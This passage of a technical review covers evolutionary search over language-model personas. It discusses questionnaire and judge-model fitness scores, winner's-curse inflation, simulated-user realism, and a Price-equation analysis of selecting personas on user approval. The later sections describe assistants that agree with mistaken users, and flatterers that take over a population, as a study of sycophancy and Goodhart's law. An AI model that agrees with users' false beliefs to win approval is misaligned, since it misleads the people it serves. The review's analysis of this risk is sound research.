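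The same study shows that a prompt can easily change the score. The prompts described a trait at nine levels with adjectives such as "cooperative" and qualifiers such as "extremely". In eleven of the twelve models tested this way, the requested level and the questionnaire score correlated at 0.80 or higher on average. An evolutionary search could therefore maximise the agreeableness score by filling the persona with synonyms for "agreeable", and the score would then mostly reflect the wording of the prompt. The same circularity affects the work of Wang, Jia and colleagues, who checked their eight-weight personas with Myers-Briggs questionnaires, which sort people into sixteen types. They also note that earlier studies had assigned ChatGPT to two different types.

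Work from 2025 and 2026 is divided on whether models' self-reports match their behaviour. Tosato and colleagues cite several studies in which the two correlated and another that disputes whether human personality tests are valid for models at all. *Stable Personas* (2026) found that in long conversations, the self-report scores of strongly expressed personas rose by 0.20 on average between the sixth and eighteenth turns. Observers' ratings of the same personas fell by between 2.7 and 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described them, a decline that a developer relying on the questionnaire would have missed.

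The relationship also differs between models. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, found correlations ranging from −0.48 to 0.87 between personas' agreeableness scores and their agreement with users across thirteen small models. Developers should therefore test the relationship on their own model before starting a search. Thirty varied personas would be enough for a rough check. If the questionnaire doesn't rank them in roughly the same order as their behaviour does, developers shouldn't use it to choose which ones reproduce.

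### Whether persona text changes accuracy

Accuracy looks like a safer fitness score because answers can be checked against a key, but selection can raise it only if some persona texts make the model more accurate than others.

The early evidence was discouraging. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested four families of models on 2,410 factual questions and found that adding a persona to the system prompt did not improve performance over having none. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compared 162 personas with a control of thirty paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" in seven models. Results varied more between personas than between paraphrases on all five sets of questions, so personas had an effect beyond that of rewording the prompt. That variation does not necessarily mean improvement, however,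 because some of the questions concerned beliefs and values, and a persona can also make performance worse.

*Principled Personas* (2025) found more favourable results for expert roles, which often helped or made no difference and occasionally did harm. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, frequently lowered performance even in the largest models tested. Rewording personas during an evolutionary search tends to add such details, and a search that scores only charm or style does not select against them.

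The largest recent effect is a drop in accuracy. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Accuracy was 71.6 per cent without a persona, 68.0 with a very short expert persona and 66.3 with a long one. Hu and colleagues suggest that the persona pushes the model towards following instructions at the expense of recalling facts, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

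They also give a mathematics example, in which a model was asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36 and received 9 out of 10. With a mathematician persona, it miscounted the outcomes and received 1.5. The example comes from MT-Bench, which has only ten open-ended questions in each category, so one failure of that size lowers a model's category average by 0.75. Hu and colleagues report category changes ranging from −0.65 for coding to +0.65 for extracting information from text. These figures are much weaker evidence than the MMLU result because each is based on only ten questions.

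In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that assigning a model a role barely changed its accuracy. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers from 1 to 5. Accuracy averaged 4.054 with no role, 4.052 with a simple instruction such as "You are an expert economist", and 4.005 and 3.986 with detailed roles chosen by two automatic methods. The questions had no answer key, so these scores depend on Claude Haiku 4.5's judgment of accuracy.

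In these tests, the effect of an expert persona on factual accuracy ranged from a small gain to a loss of several percentage points. None of the tests used the leading models of 2026, and newer models could respond differently. On this evidence, persona text can lower accuracy more than it can raise it, so selection for accuracy should mostly favour short, plain prompts. This fits the SPRIG result that role descriptions rarely survived a search that selected prompts by test score.

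The size of these effects also has to be compared with the effect of trivial changes in the test. Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, gave about 5,000 multiple-choice questions to 41 personas in each of five small open models. They used four ways of wording the persona, four ways of posing the question and three temperatures, or 48 settings in all. Their measure of accuracy instability is the average gap between two settings. If a persona's accuracy is $a_i$ in setting $i$ and there are $m$ settings, the gap is

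$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} |a_i - a_j|$$

Averaged over personas, the gap was 1.0 percentage point for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 3.0 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 6.6 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. For the Llama model and the smaller Qwen model, changing the setting could hide or reverse most of the persona effects described above. The wording of the question mattered more than the temperature.

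Guerra-Solano and Li then compared a setting that gave stable results with one that gave unstable results, and the best and worst personas changed in every model. Individual answers also shifted more than the total scores suggest. In the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, a typical persona was right in all 48 settings on only 42 per cent of the questions it ever answered correctly. This standard is strict, since a single wrong answer counts as a failure, but the result means that two personas with the same score may answer quite different questions correctly in a given setting.

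### What judge models reward

For open-ended answers, developers often replace human raters with a judge model, a language model that scores answers. A judge is fast but has predictable biases. It tends to favour longer answers, and when comparing two answers it can favour one position over the other. It may also prefer text that resembles its own. To counter position bias, Hu and colleagues showed each pair in both orders. Xiao and colleagues hid which prompt had produced each answer, shuffled the answers and used a judge from a different company.

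Format is harder to control because it is part of the answer. Hu and colleagues asked a model to draft an email seeking a supervisor's comments on a financial report. The plain version scored 7 out of 10. With a writer persona, the model added a subject line, a courteous opening and a numbered list of points for comment, and the email scored 9. Some of these changes improved the email. On science questions, though, they say the persona added no factual knowledge and moved the answer towards a structure that better matched the judge's expectations.

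A search that used such a judge would tend to lengthen personas, while a search on MMLU would shorten them, so the developer's choice between a judge and an answer key may determine how long the persona ends up. The effect on safety also grows with length. On one test of harmful requests, a detailed "safety monitor" persona raised refusals by 17.7 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for the shortest version.

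Asking a judge to rate each criterion separately makes these trade-offs visible. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, the better of the two automatic methods for choosing a role raised the rating for depth of expertise from 3.638 to 3.923 but lowered clarity from 4.896 to 4.550. The answers were also substantially longer, so some of the gain in depth may reflect a preference for longer answers in the judge's ratings. The overall average fell slightly, from 4.390 to 4.382. A search using this average would have rejected the role, but it would have chosen the role by a wide margin if the developer had left clarity out of the criteria.

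The mix of questions influenced the result as much as the list of ratings did. The role gained 0.027 points on questions that sought advice and lost 0.116 on questions that asked for an explanation. About three quarters of the questions sought advice, and at those rates the role would have come out ahead if the share had been above roughly 81 per cent. Neither result would show that one persona is better in general, so a developer needs to know what users will ask to choose sensibly. How to combine several ratings without hiding such conflicts is a question for the design of the whole fitness test.

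### Why the winner's score is too high

Even an honest and relevant score misleads when a search reports its maximum. Suppose 50 personas all have a true accuracy of 70 per cent, and each answers 100 questions. Chance alone spreads their scores, with a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.046$$

or 4.6 percentage points. The scores roughly follow a normal distribution. The chance that all 50 independent draws from a standard normal distribution fall below $z$ is $\Phi(z)^{50}$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability. Differentiating gives the density of the largest draw, and its average is

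$$E[\max] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \cdot 50\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{49}\,dz \approx 2.25$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The top persona will therefore score about $70 + 2.25 \times 4.6 \approx 80$ per cent on average. Its apparent gain of ten points is entirely luck. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to 1.45 points and the winner shows about 73 per cent. A longer search makes matters worse, though slowly. The best of 1,000 equal personas lies about 3.24 standard errors above the average, or near 85 per cent on 100 questions.

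The personas usually all answer the same questions, some of which are hard for all of them. Their scores therefore rise and fall together, and the top score stands out less. If the errors of any two personas correlate at 0.75, the inflation halves, and the best of 50 scores about 75 per cent on 100 questions.

Real differences between personas help less than one might hope. Let true accuracy vary between personas with a standard deviation $\tau$ of one percentage point, and take the errors as independent again. The share of a winner's lead that is real is, on average,

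$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \mathrm{SE}^2}$$

With 100 questions, this share is $1/(1+21)$, or less than 5 per cent. The winner appears to be about 10.6 points above average, but its true advantage is about 0.5 points. With 1,000 questions, the share rises to 32 per cent, and the real gain is about 1.3 points. Animal breeders use the same reasoning when they predict the improvement in offspring by multiplying the selected parents' advantage by heritability, the inherited share of the variation. If persona text hardly affects accuracy, $\tau$ is tiny, and a search can run for many generations while selecting almost only noise.

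The developer therefore needs to test the winner on questions that were not used in the search. The winner's score on them is an unbiased estimate, and in the example with 50 equal personas it would fall back to about 70 per cent. The test must be large enough to detect the gain the developer claims. Measuring the difference between the winner and the original persona with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 4,200 questions for each persona if they answered separate sets. Fewer are usually needed if both answer the same questions.

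A developer can use such a test only once in this way. A developer who tries five finalists on it and keeps the best is selecting again, so the new winner's score is inflated too, though by less. New questions in the old format also can't rule out that the persona won because it suited that format. Since Guerra-Solano and Li found that the best persona changed with the setting, the final test should vary the wording of the questions as well as their content.

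## Scoring a whole set of personas for variety and realism

Developers often test an assistant on simulated users before real people use it, and those simulated users need to be varied. A search that scored each one separately for how human it seemed could return the same convincing user ten times. Individual scores are enough for finding one user who makes an assistant fail, as in the telecom experiment described earlier, but a search for a realistic population has to score the whole set.

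### Why simulated users are too easy

Language models given a plain prompt simulate customers who are unusually easy to serve. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks with an agent, an assistant that can also take actions such as changing an order. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The simulators all wrote in much the same cooperative style, gave their details at the start, and adapted to the agent's mistakes instead of objecting. Agents succeeded more often with the simulators than with people.

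The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of likeness to real users, while groups of people compared with one another averaged 92.7. Four models fine-tuned to imitate users or write in a human-like way scored between 46.9 and 67.2, so such fine-tuning does not guarantee realism.

The behavioural part of this index compares averages. If $M$ is the simulator's average on some measure and $H$ is the human average, the similarity is

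$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

If people write 9 words per message and a simulator writes 54, the similarity index is about 29. Ten identical simulated users who each wrote 9 words per message would score 100, so the index can reveal unrealistic averages but not a lack of variety.

Simulated users also inflate agents' scores unevenly. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 shopping tasks that an agent had attempted five times each with a simulated user, with three tasks at each level of success from none to all five. This selection set the simulated success rate at 50 per cent, compared with 45.2 per cent for participants in the United States. On tasks with a simulated rate of 60 per cent, the agent succeeded with only 39.0 per cent of people, but on tasks where every simulated run had failed, it succeeded with 30.8 per cent. Chance may explain part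 of this last gap, because some tasks that fail five times would succeed on a sixth attempt.

The results also differed between groups, which the averages do not show. The agent succeeded with 50.6 per cent of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation's success rate was about right on average for the first group and more than ten percentage points too high for the second.

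### Evolving a program that writes personas

In *Persona Generators*, researchers at Google DeepMind evolve a program that can write a varied set of personas for any setting. The program receives a description of the setting, such as an economy in 2035 in which machines do nearly all office work, and usually two or three attitudes on which people there might differ. A language model, Gemma 3 27B, first sketches 25 people one after another, so that each can differ from those before. It then expands each sketch into a full persona.

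Each persona answers a questionnaire about the setting. Before each answer, the model considers what kind of situation this is, what kind of person the persona is, and what such a person would do. The simulation clears the persona's memory after every question so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. Averaging each persona's answers for each attitude turns the 25 personas into 25 points in a space with one dimension per attitude.

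Six measures of how those points are spread form the fitness:

- Coverage is the share of 10,000 random points that lie within a fixed distance of some persona. The researchers set this distance so that an evenly scattered set of the same size would cover at least 99 per cent.
- Hull volume is the volume of the smallest convex shape that contains all the personas.
- Average distance is the mean gap between two personas.
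- Minimum distance is the gap between the two most similar personas, which exposes near-duplicates.
- Dispersion is the radius of the largest empty region, so lower is better.
- Divergence measures how far the set departs from an even scatter, and again lower is better.

A search that used only one of these measures could score well on it without producing a good set of personas. For example, a few extreme personas are enough to give a large hull volume, even if there are none in the middle.

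The researchers ran the search with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models edit programs. It evolved ten separate subpopulations, called islands, over 500 iterations. Keeping the islands separate gives different designs time to develop before one early success spreads to all of them. Each island kept its best program on each of the six measures, so the search could hold up to 60 leading programs. Roughly every 100 iterations, AlphaEvolve replaced the programs on the weakest islands with copies from the strongest.

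Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the edits. Some of its instructions asked for personas at the extreme ends of each attitude, and another asked for an idea so strange that nobody else would think of it. The instructions therefore steered the search toward extremes, which raise a variety score, instead of leaving it to find them by trial and error.

The researchers used 40 questionnaires for training and validation and kept ten for the final test. The table gives the results on those ten, and its last column shows a separate comparison with human answers.

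| Source of personas | Coverage | Hull volume | Average distance | Share of human range covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best evolved program | 0.82 | 0.36 | 2.72 | 62.9% |
| Nemotron Personas, a dataset based on US population statistics | 0.73 | 0.24 | 2.56 | 51.5% |
| Program that Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote for variety | 0.65 | 0.18 | 2.41 | 54.1% |
| Program that writes formative memories | 0.49 | 0.05 | 1.48 | 44.0% |
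| A name and nothing else | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 28.1% |

The lead over Claude's single rewrite suggests that repeated testing and editing helped. But the researchers report no error bars, and ten questionnaires is a small sample. Claude's program also came closer to an even scatter both on the training questionnaires and when each program wrote 100 personas.

In the Nemotron Personas dataset, the average distance between personas was 2.56 in samples of 25 but 0.90 in samples of 100. Drawing more personas at random from the same dataset shouldn't change the average distance, so either one figure is wrong or the two tests differed in some other way.

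The researchers asked three language models to judge whether 1,000 evolved personas were realistic, and the models accepted between 93.0 and 99.2 per cent of them. The rejected personas included a medical student with the financial skills of a hedge-fund manager. The researchers also compared 100 personas from each source with 1,000 people's answers to the Big Five Inventory. The evolved personas covered more of the human range than any baseline, and 98 per cent of them fell within it.

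The search took about 1,000 calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25 million to Gemma, or roughly 50,000 Gemma calls per iteration. Using the finished program takes much less compute. Its coverage was still 0.75 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 0.81 with Qwen 3.5 27B, so it transferred to other models better than the telecom persona did.

A set of personas that covers every attitude evenly will not usually match the proportions found among real users, which affects any average calculated from it. Suppose an agent completes 80 per cent of tasks for ordinary users and 30 per cent for hostile ones. If 2 per cent of real users are hostile, its true success rate is 79 per cent, but a test set in which 20 per cent are hostile would give 70 per cent. Such a set is useful for finding the weakness, but the developer has to reweight the results to estimate how often users will meet it.

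### Adding likeness to real users

Persona Policies, the method in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, scores whole conversations and compares them with real ones. For each customer-service task, its evolved program outlines a set of users and assigns behaviours to each, starting from a list of four (terse, sceptical, frustrated and ambiguous). It then writes instructions for playing each user, changing only how the user pursues the goal and not the goal itself.

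A behavioural fingerprint describes the user's side of each conversation with 19 numbers. Eight describe style, such as words per message and the rate of polite phrases. Three describe how the user gives information, five how they handle uncertainty, and three how they react to errors. A classifier trained on real conversations and on conversations from the default simulator estimates the probability that a fingerprint came from a person. The average of these probabilities, $\bar P$, is the human-likeness score.

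The coverage score compares the set of evolved fingerprints $F$ with the set of real ones $H$:

$$\mathrm{err} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\min_{f \in F}\lVert h-f\rVert + \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\min_{h \in H}\lVert f-h\rVert$$

$$B = \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\mathrm{err}}{2d}\right)$$

The first sum is large if some real users have no evolved user near them, and the second is large if some evolved users resemble nobody real. Here $d$ is the average distance between two real users. If $d$ is 5 and the two sums come to 2.5 and 1.5, then $B = 1 - 4/10 = 0.6$. Averaging over tasks gives $\bar B$, and the fitness is

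$$M = \lambda_h \bar P + \lambda_b \bar B, \qquad \lambda_h + \lambda_b = 1$$

The weight on coverage rises during the search as the number of personas per task grows from five to ten.

The second term, coverage, is included because the classifier can mistake unrealistic simulated users for people. It was trained only on people and the default simulator, so it may classify anything that differs from the simulator in the right direction as human. In one version, three measures of message length made up about two thirds of its feature importance. Real users in that comparison averaged 9.2 words per message, and the default simulator averaged 54.6. A simulated user who replied "ok" to everything might pass as human, although its fingerprint would be far from most real ones. With equal weights, a set with a human-likeness of 0.95 and a coverage of zero scores 0.475, while a set with a human-likeness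 of 0.75 and a coverage of 0.60 scores 0.675.

With a Qwen model playing shoppers, fitness was 0.077 for the default simulator, 0.196 for a single prompt asking for ten personas, and 0.693 after evolution. The evolved set's coverage was 0.602, close to the 0.614 reported for real users. The comparison favors the evolved set because it had ten personas per task, while the human groups had three members each, and a larger group is more likely to include someone near each real user.

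The coverage term does not fully solve the problem with the classifier. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the evolved users had an average human probability of 0.990, about the same as real people's 0.989. But their similarity to people on the four groups of features averaged only 49.7, compared with 81.4 for real users. This was higher than the default simulator's 37.3, but the evolved users had become slightly less like people in how they handled uncertainty and gave information.

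Both terms also depend on the same 19 numbers, so the search can exploit anything those numbers leave out. To test this, the researchers repeated the search with sentence embeddings, which are numerical representations of what a text means, and reached a human-likeness of 0.70. However, no simulator overlapped with the real users in this space, and the two-sided coverage score stopped being informative. The researchers kept only the first sum, which removed the penalty for evolved users who resemble no real user. The repeat shows that the search can improve a different score, but that score lacked this penalty.

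Another experiment began with four cooperative behaviours: polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient. The final human-likeness was 0.84, compared with 0.80 when the search began with the original list, and the researchers conclude that the search learned friction from the data. That conclusion seems too strong, because the model that wrote feedback for the search still had instructions to criticise users for being overly cooperative and for a lack of typos or pushback.

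### Keeping the best candidate of each kind

Selecting on one score tends to fill a population with relatives of an early high scorer. MAP-Elites, a method that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, prevents this by dividing candidates into bins by behaviour and keeping the best one in each bin.

Suppose a developer sorts assistant personas into bins by warmth and reply length, and scores them for accuracy. A cool, brief persona with 72 per cent accuracy replaces one with 70 per cent in the same bin. It stays even if a warm, talkative persona has 75 per cent, because that persona is in a different bin. The developer ends up with a map of the most accurate persona of each type and can see whether warmer personas are less accurate, and by how much.

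Persona Policies defines its bins by human-likeness and coverage, which are also the two parts of its fitness. The archive therefore mainly preserves different trade-offs between them, such as a program that writes a few very convincing users and another that writes a wider range. Like the Google DeepMind search, it also uses islands. It has five, and some programs move between them.

### Judgements from people

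The researchers also asked people to read conversations and say whether the customer was a person or a bot. They dropped four annotators who failed an attention check, which left 16 annotators and 87 conversations. The annotators rated the customer as human in 80.4 per cent of judgements for Persona Policies, 80.0 per cent for real people and 46.5 per cent for the default simulator.

The gap between the evolved users and the default simulator is large. The near-tie with real people is less precise than it looks, because each of the three sources supplied only about 29 of the 87 conversations. The annotators also judged one conversation at a time, so their answers can't show whether the evolved users appear in realistic proportions. The classifier's probabilities correlated with the annotators' judgements at 0.49, so the classifier is a useful but far from complete substitute for asking people.

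A second study tested whether training on the evolved users makes a better agent. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a Gemma model, one on conversations with the default simulator and the other on a mixture that included evolved users. Thirty-six people then tried both agents in 239 live chats, without knowing which was which. The agent trained on the default simulator completed 29.5 per cent of its tasks, and the one trained on the mixture completed 36.4 per cent. This is a gain of 6.9 percentage points, which the abstract reports as a relative gain of 23 per cent.

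With 116 chats for one agent and 123 for the other, the standard error of that difference is about 6 points if the chats are independent, so the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −5 to +19 points. The researchers also compared the agents within tasks and estimated that the new training doubled the odds of success, a more favourable result than the raw rates. Participants reported unwanted actions in 10.2 per cent of chats with the new agent and 18.6 per cent with the other. This is encouraging but uncertain at this sample size.

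These chats were also partly artificial, because participants played assigned customers and on-screen cards suggested what to say next and sometimes what the customer might be feeling.

### Varied personas for creative answers

Varied personas can also help a model give a wider range of answers to one question. The assistant takes on each persona in turn, without a simulated user. Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) evolved personas for this purpose in *Breaking Homogeneity*, scoring them by how far apart their descriptions were in an embedding space. The search picks isolated personas as parents, has a language model rewrite them using written feedback on their scores, and removes near-duplicates. A separate algorithm then chooses a small set whose two closest members are as far apart as possible.

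One test was to think of unusual uses for everyday objects such as a tin can. Evolved personas raised the spread of the answers from 1.42 to 2.53 and a judge model's creativity rating from 2.72 to 3.10. Usefulness fell from 4.30 to 4.08. Randomly chosen personas raised creativity to 2.96, nearly two thirds of the gain from evolved personas, but raised the spread only to 1.54.

Asking for creativity directly had a larger effect. Moon and colleagues report that adding evolved personas to a prompt designed for creativity increased the spread by 18.6 per cent, to 6.11, so the prompt alone must have reached about 5.2, twice what the personas achieved alone. Usefulness was only 3.38 with the combination, so the more varied ideas were also less practical.

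The sets of personas that produce the widest range of ideas may represent very few people. Moon and colleagues selected two sets from the same pool, one to represent the pool and the other to be as spread out as possible. At the same distance, the representative set covered 90.1 per cent of the pool and the spread-out set covered 0.5 per cent. A spread-out set may suit brainstorming, but it would be a poor sample of customers.

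Moon and colleagues tested whether more distant personas give more distant answers, and found moderate evidence that they do. Across 14 configurations, the correlation between persona distance and answer distance was 0.40 on the unusual-uses test, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.19 to 0.78. On a set of open-ended questions it was 0.55, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.81. More convincingly, switching from a representative set of personas to a spread-out one increased the variety of answers in all twelve matched comparisons.

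### Varied answers and similar conduct

The same gap between description and behaviour affects the search in *Persona Generators*. One of its evolved personas, a former electrician named Elias, says "My AGI Threat Appraisal is sky-high at 0.91", and the questionnaire then measures his AGI threat appraisal. As with a single persona, the score may mostly reflect the wording of the description. New questionnaires don't remove the problem, because the program still receives the names of the attitudes they measure. A persona might therefore strongly agree on a questionnaire that it stands up for itself, but then accept an agent's first refusal.

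Clearing each persona's memory between questions also leaves out behavior that develops over time, such as a customer being patient with one mistake but angry after the third.

The researchers also looked at how personas behaved in two settings, telling jokes and dealing with a car crash. In the crash, the baseline personas stayed polite even after a distracted driver had badly damaged their car. One evolved pair argued until they agreed to call the police, while another pair comforted each other and one offered a biscuit. Embeddings of the text were also more spread out for the evolved personas. These results suggest that some of the variety carries over to behavior, but the detailed evidence consists of selected examples, and the researchers acknowledge that embeddings do not reliably separate differences in meaning from differences in style. Two customers who give in equally easily could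 therefore have very different embeddings because they use different words.

A better test would put every persona in the same difficult situation several times and record what each one does, such as accepting a wrong refund, asking for a supervisor or leaving. Repetition matters because a model's choices vary by chance even with one persona. Moon and colleagues made a similar comparison with answers to open-ended questions. They took the average distance between answers from different personas and subtracted the average distance between answers from the same persona. The result was 0.068 for random personas and 0.126 for evolved ones. Doing the same with recorded actions would give a search a variety score that would not rise just because personas described themselves differently.

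## Why selecting on approval can lower accuracy

Selecting assistant personas for user approval increases whatever traits correlate with approval among those personas, and accuracy may not be one of them. The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price derived around 1970, gives the size and direction of this effect.

### The Price equation

Let $q_i$ be the share of the population that has persona $i$, $w_i$ its fitness and $z_i$ its value on some trait, such as accuracy. A bar marks an average over the population. From one generation to the next, the average trait changes by

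$$\Delta\bar z = \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{w}{\bar w},\, z\right) + \mathrm{E}\!\left(\frac{w}{\bar w}\,\Delta z\right)$$

The change is the trait's covariance with relative fitness, plus a term for change during transmission. Relative fitness is a persona's fitness divided by the average. The covariance is positive if personas with more of the trait tend to be fitter, and negative if they tend to be less fit. The transmission term is the average difference in the trait between offspring and parent, with each parent weighted by its number of offspring.

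The selection term is easy to derive. After selection, a persona's share is $q_i' = q_i w_i/\bar w$. If offspring copy their parents exactly, then

$$\Delta\bar z = \sum_i q_i' z_i - \sum_i q_i z_i = \sum_i q_i\left(\frac{w_i}{\bar w}-1\right) z_i$$

Relative fitness averages 1, so the last sum is the covariance by definition.

The Price equation assumes nothing about users, so it can't show that they like agreement. Critics have dismissed it as a tautology for similar reasons. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, accepts that it is one but argues that splitting the change into two parts is useful in itself. A developer still has to measure the covariance, and measure it again in later generations, because selection changes the population on which the covariance depends.

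The transmission term is easy to overlook. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* gives the hypothetical example of songs that become simpler with each generation of singers. In genetics, selection would be the only plausible cause of such a steady trend, but singers might also simplify songs as they learn them. A language model may likewise change personas in a consistent direction as it rewords them. The control proposed earlier, rewording personas for many generations without selection, estimates this term. The estimate is imperfect because the control weights all personas equally, whereas the equation gives more weight to those that reproduce most.

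### Four personas

The figures in this example are invented. Four personas start out equally common. Accuracy is the share of all questions a persona answers correctly, agreement is how often it gives in to a mistaken user, and approval is the measure of fitness.

| Persona | Accuracy | Agreement with a mistaken user | Approval | Share after one generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 19.2% |
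| B | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 23.1% |
| C | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 26.9% |
| D | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 30.8% |

Approval averages 0.65, and its covariance with accuracy is −0.0106. Dividing the covariance by the average gives a change of −0.016, so without mutation mean accuracy falls from 0.788 to 0.771 in one generation. Approval's covariance with agreement is 0.0338, so by the same calculation mean agreement rises by 0.052, from 0.475 to 0.527. If the model that writes the offspring also made each one 0.02 more agreeable than its parent, the rise would be 0.072.

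Mean approval also rises, from 0.650 to 0.669, and a developer who tracked only approval would see steady progress. After ten generations, D makes up 75 per cent of the population, mean approval is 0.77 and mean accuracy is 0.68. D passes 99 per cent after 35 generations, and eventually only D remains. A developer who kept only the top scorer would have selected D immediately.

These calculations treat the population as very large. With only a few dozen personas, chance could remove D early on.

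### When the argument fails

Accuracy fell because agreement earned approval and the agreeable personas were less accurate. Frank shows how to separate the two influences. Suppose approval depends on accuracy $z$ and agreement $y$ through a regression, $w = \beta_z z + \beta_y y + \varepsilon$. The selection term then becomes

$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z = \beta_z\,\mathrm{Var}(z) + \beta_y\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,z)$$

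If agreement has no effect on approval, $\beta_y$ is zero, and so is the second part. Selection then raises accuracy as long as accuracy increases approval, even slightly.

If agreement raises approval, selecting on approval will lower accuracy unless accuracy raises approval enough to outweigh that effect. Among the four personas, accuracy has a variance of 0.0092 and a covariance with agreement of −0.0291, so an extra point of accuracy must raise approval more than 3.15 times as much as an extra point of agreement does. The multiple is this high because the personas differ much more in agreement than in accuracy. Real searches could well have the same imbalance, since persona text often has only a small effect on accuracy.

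The result changes when raters can detect errors. In the next table, each persona's approval is its original figure minus a penalty for its error rate. With a penalty of 1, each percentage point of wrong answers lowers approval by one point.

| Penalty | Approval of A, B, C, D | Mean accuracy after one generation | What remains in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.771 | D |
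| 1 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.784 | B, C and D, tied |
| 1.5 | 0.35, 0.375, 0.325, 0.275 | 0.797 | B |
| 2.2 | 0.28, 0.27, 0.15, 0.03 | 0.840 | A |

With a penalty of 1, mean accuracy still falls from its starting value of 0.788, and the most accurate persona dies out. With a penalty of 1.5, mean accuracy rises, but B beats A because B gains more fitness from its extra agreement than it loses from its extra errors. A wins only when the penalty exceeds 2. Rising accuracy therefore does not guarantee that the search will find the most accurate persona.

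Users are badly placed to penalise an assistant for repeating their false beliefs, because they will hardly notice the error. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture but have not tested that ratings favour agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies.

The argument also fails if every persona gives way equally often, because agreement then has no covariance with anything and selection can't change it. A later rewording can make agreement vary again.

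### The same rule in training on ratings

Shapira and colleagues study training on human preferences, which has no population of competing personas, but they arrive at the same kind of covariance. Here the "population" is the set of replies a model might give to one prompt. Let $r$ be the reward that a learned model of human preferences assigns to a reply, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the training. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each reply by $e^{\beta r}$ and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If $g$ is any measure of behaviour, its average changes by

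$$\Delta \bar g = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ before training. This is the selection term of the Price equation with $e^{\beta r}$ as fitness. Real training only approximates the ideal. A similar formula holds exactly for best-of-$N$ sampling, in which the model writes $N$ replies and the user sees the one with the highest reward.

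For a yes-or-no behaviour such as agreeing with a false claim, the change is

$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

Here $p$ is the original rate of agreement, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting replies. If agreeing replies carry twice the weight of correcting ones, a model that agrees 20 per cent of the time will rise to 33 per cent, while one that agrees 1 per cent of the time will rise to only about 2 per cent. This kind of training therefore has little agreement to amplify in a model that is already confident of the facts, whatever the user believes.

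Whether training raises or lowers agreement can also depend on how strong the training is. Suppose there are one correction and ten equally likely agreeing replies. Raters prefer nine of the agreeing replies to the correction 60 per cent of the time, but prefer the tenth, which is absurdly flattering, only 1 per cent of the time. The usual method of learning rewards uses log-odds, which average −0.09 over the ten comparisons. The agreeing replies therefore have a slightly lower average reward than the correction, even though raters usually prefer nine of them, and very gentle training lowers agreement. At $\beta = 1$, the nine preferred replies each have 1.5 times the weight of the correction and the tenth has almost none. The ten replies average 1.35 times the correction's weight, so agreement rises.

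Shapira and colleagues found that real rewards favoured agreement on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts containing a user's mistake.

### Goodhart's law

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) quotes Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the four-persona example, approval was a bad measure of accuracy from the start, and a quick check would have shown this. A proxy that works for most of the population but fails among the highest scorers is harder to guard against, because selection moves the population towards those personas.

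Another invented population shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 personas, 990 have accuracies spread evenly between 60 and 90 per cent, and users approve of each at a rate five points below its accuracy. The other ten are flatterers, with 60 per cent accuracy and 95 per cent approval. Across all 1,000, approval and accuracy correlate at about 0.90, which would probably satisfy a developer who checked whether approval tracked accuracy before selecting on it.

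With exact copying and selection in proportion to approval, mean accuracy rises from 75 per cent to about 81 per cent over the first ten generations, as the weaker ordinary personas disappear. But the flatterers multiply faster than any other personas. By the twentieth generation they make up 41 per cent of the population and accuracy is back to 75 per cent. By the thirtieth, accuracy is 67 per cent and falling towards 60. Stopping at generation ten would have avoided this decline, but no one could tell from the approval score that this was the time to stop.

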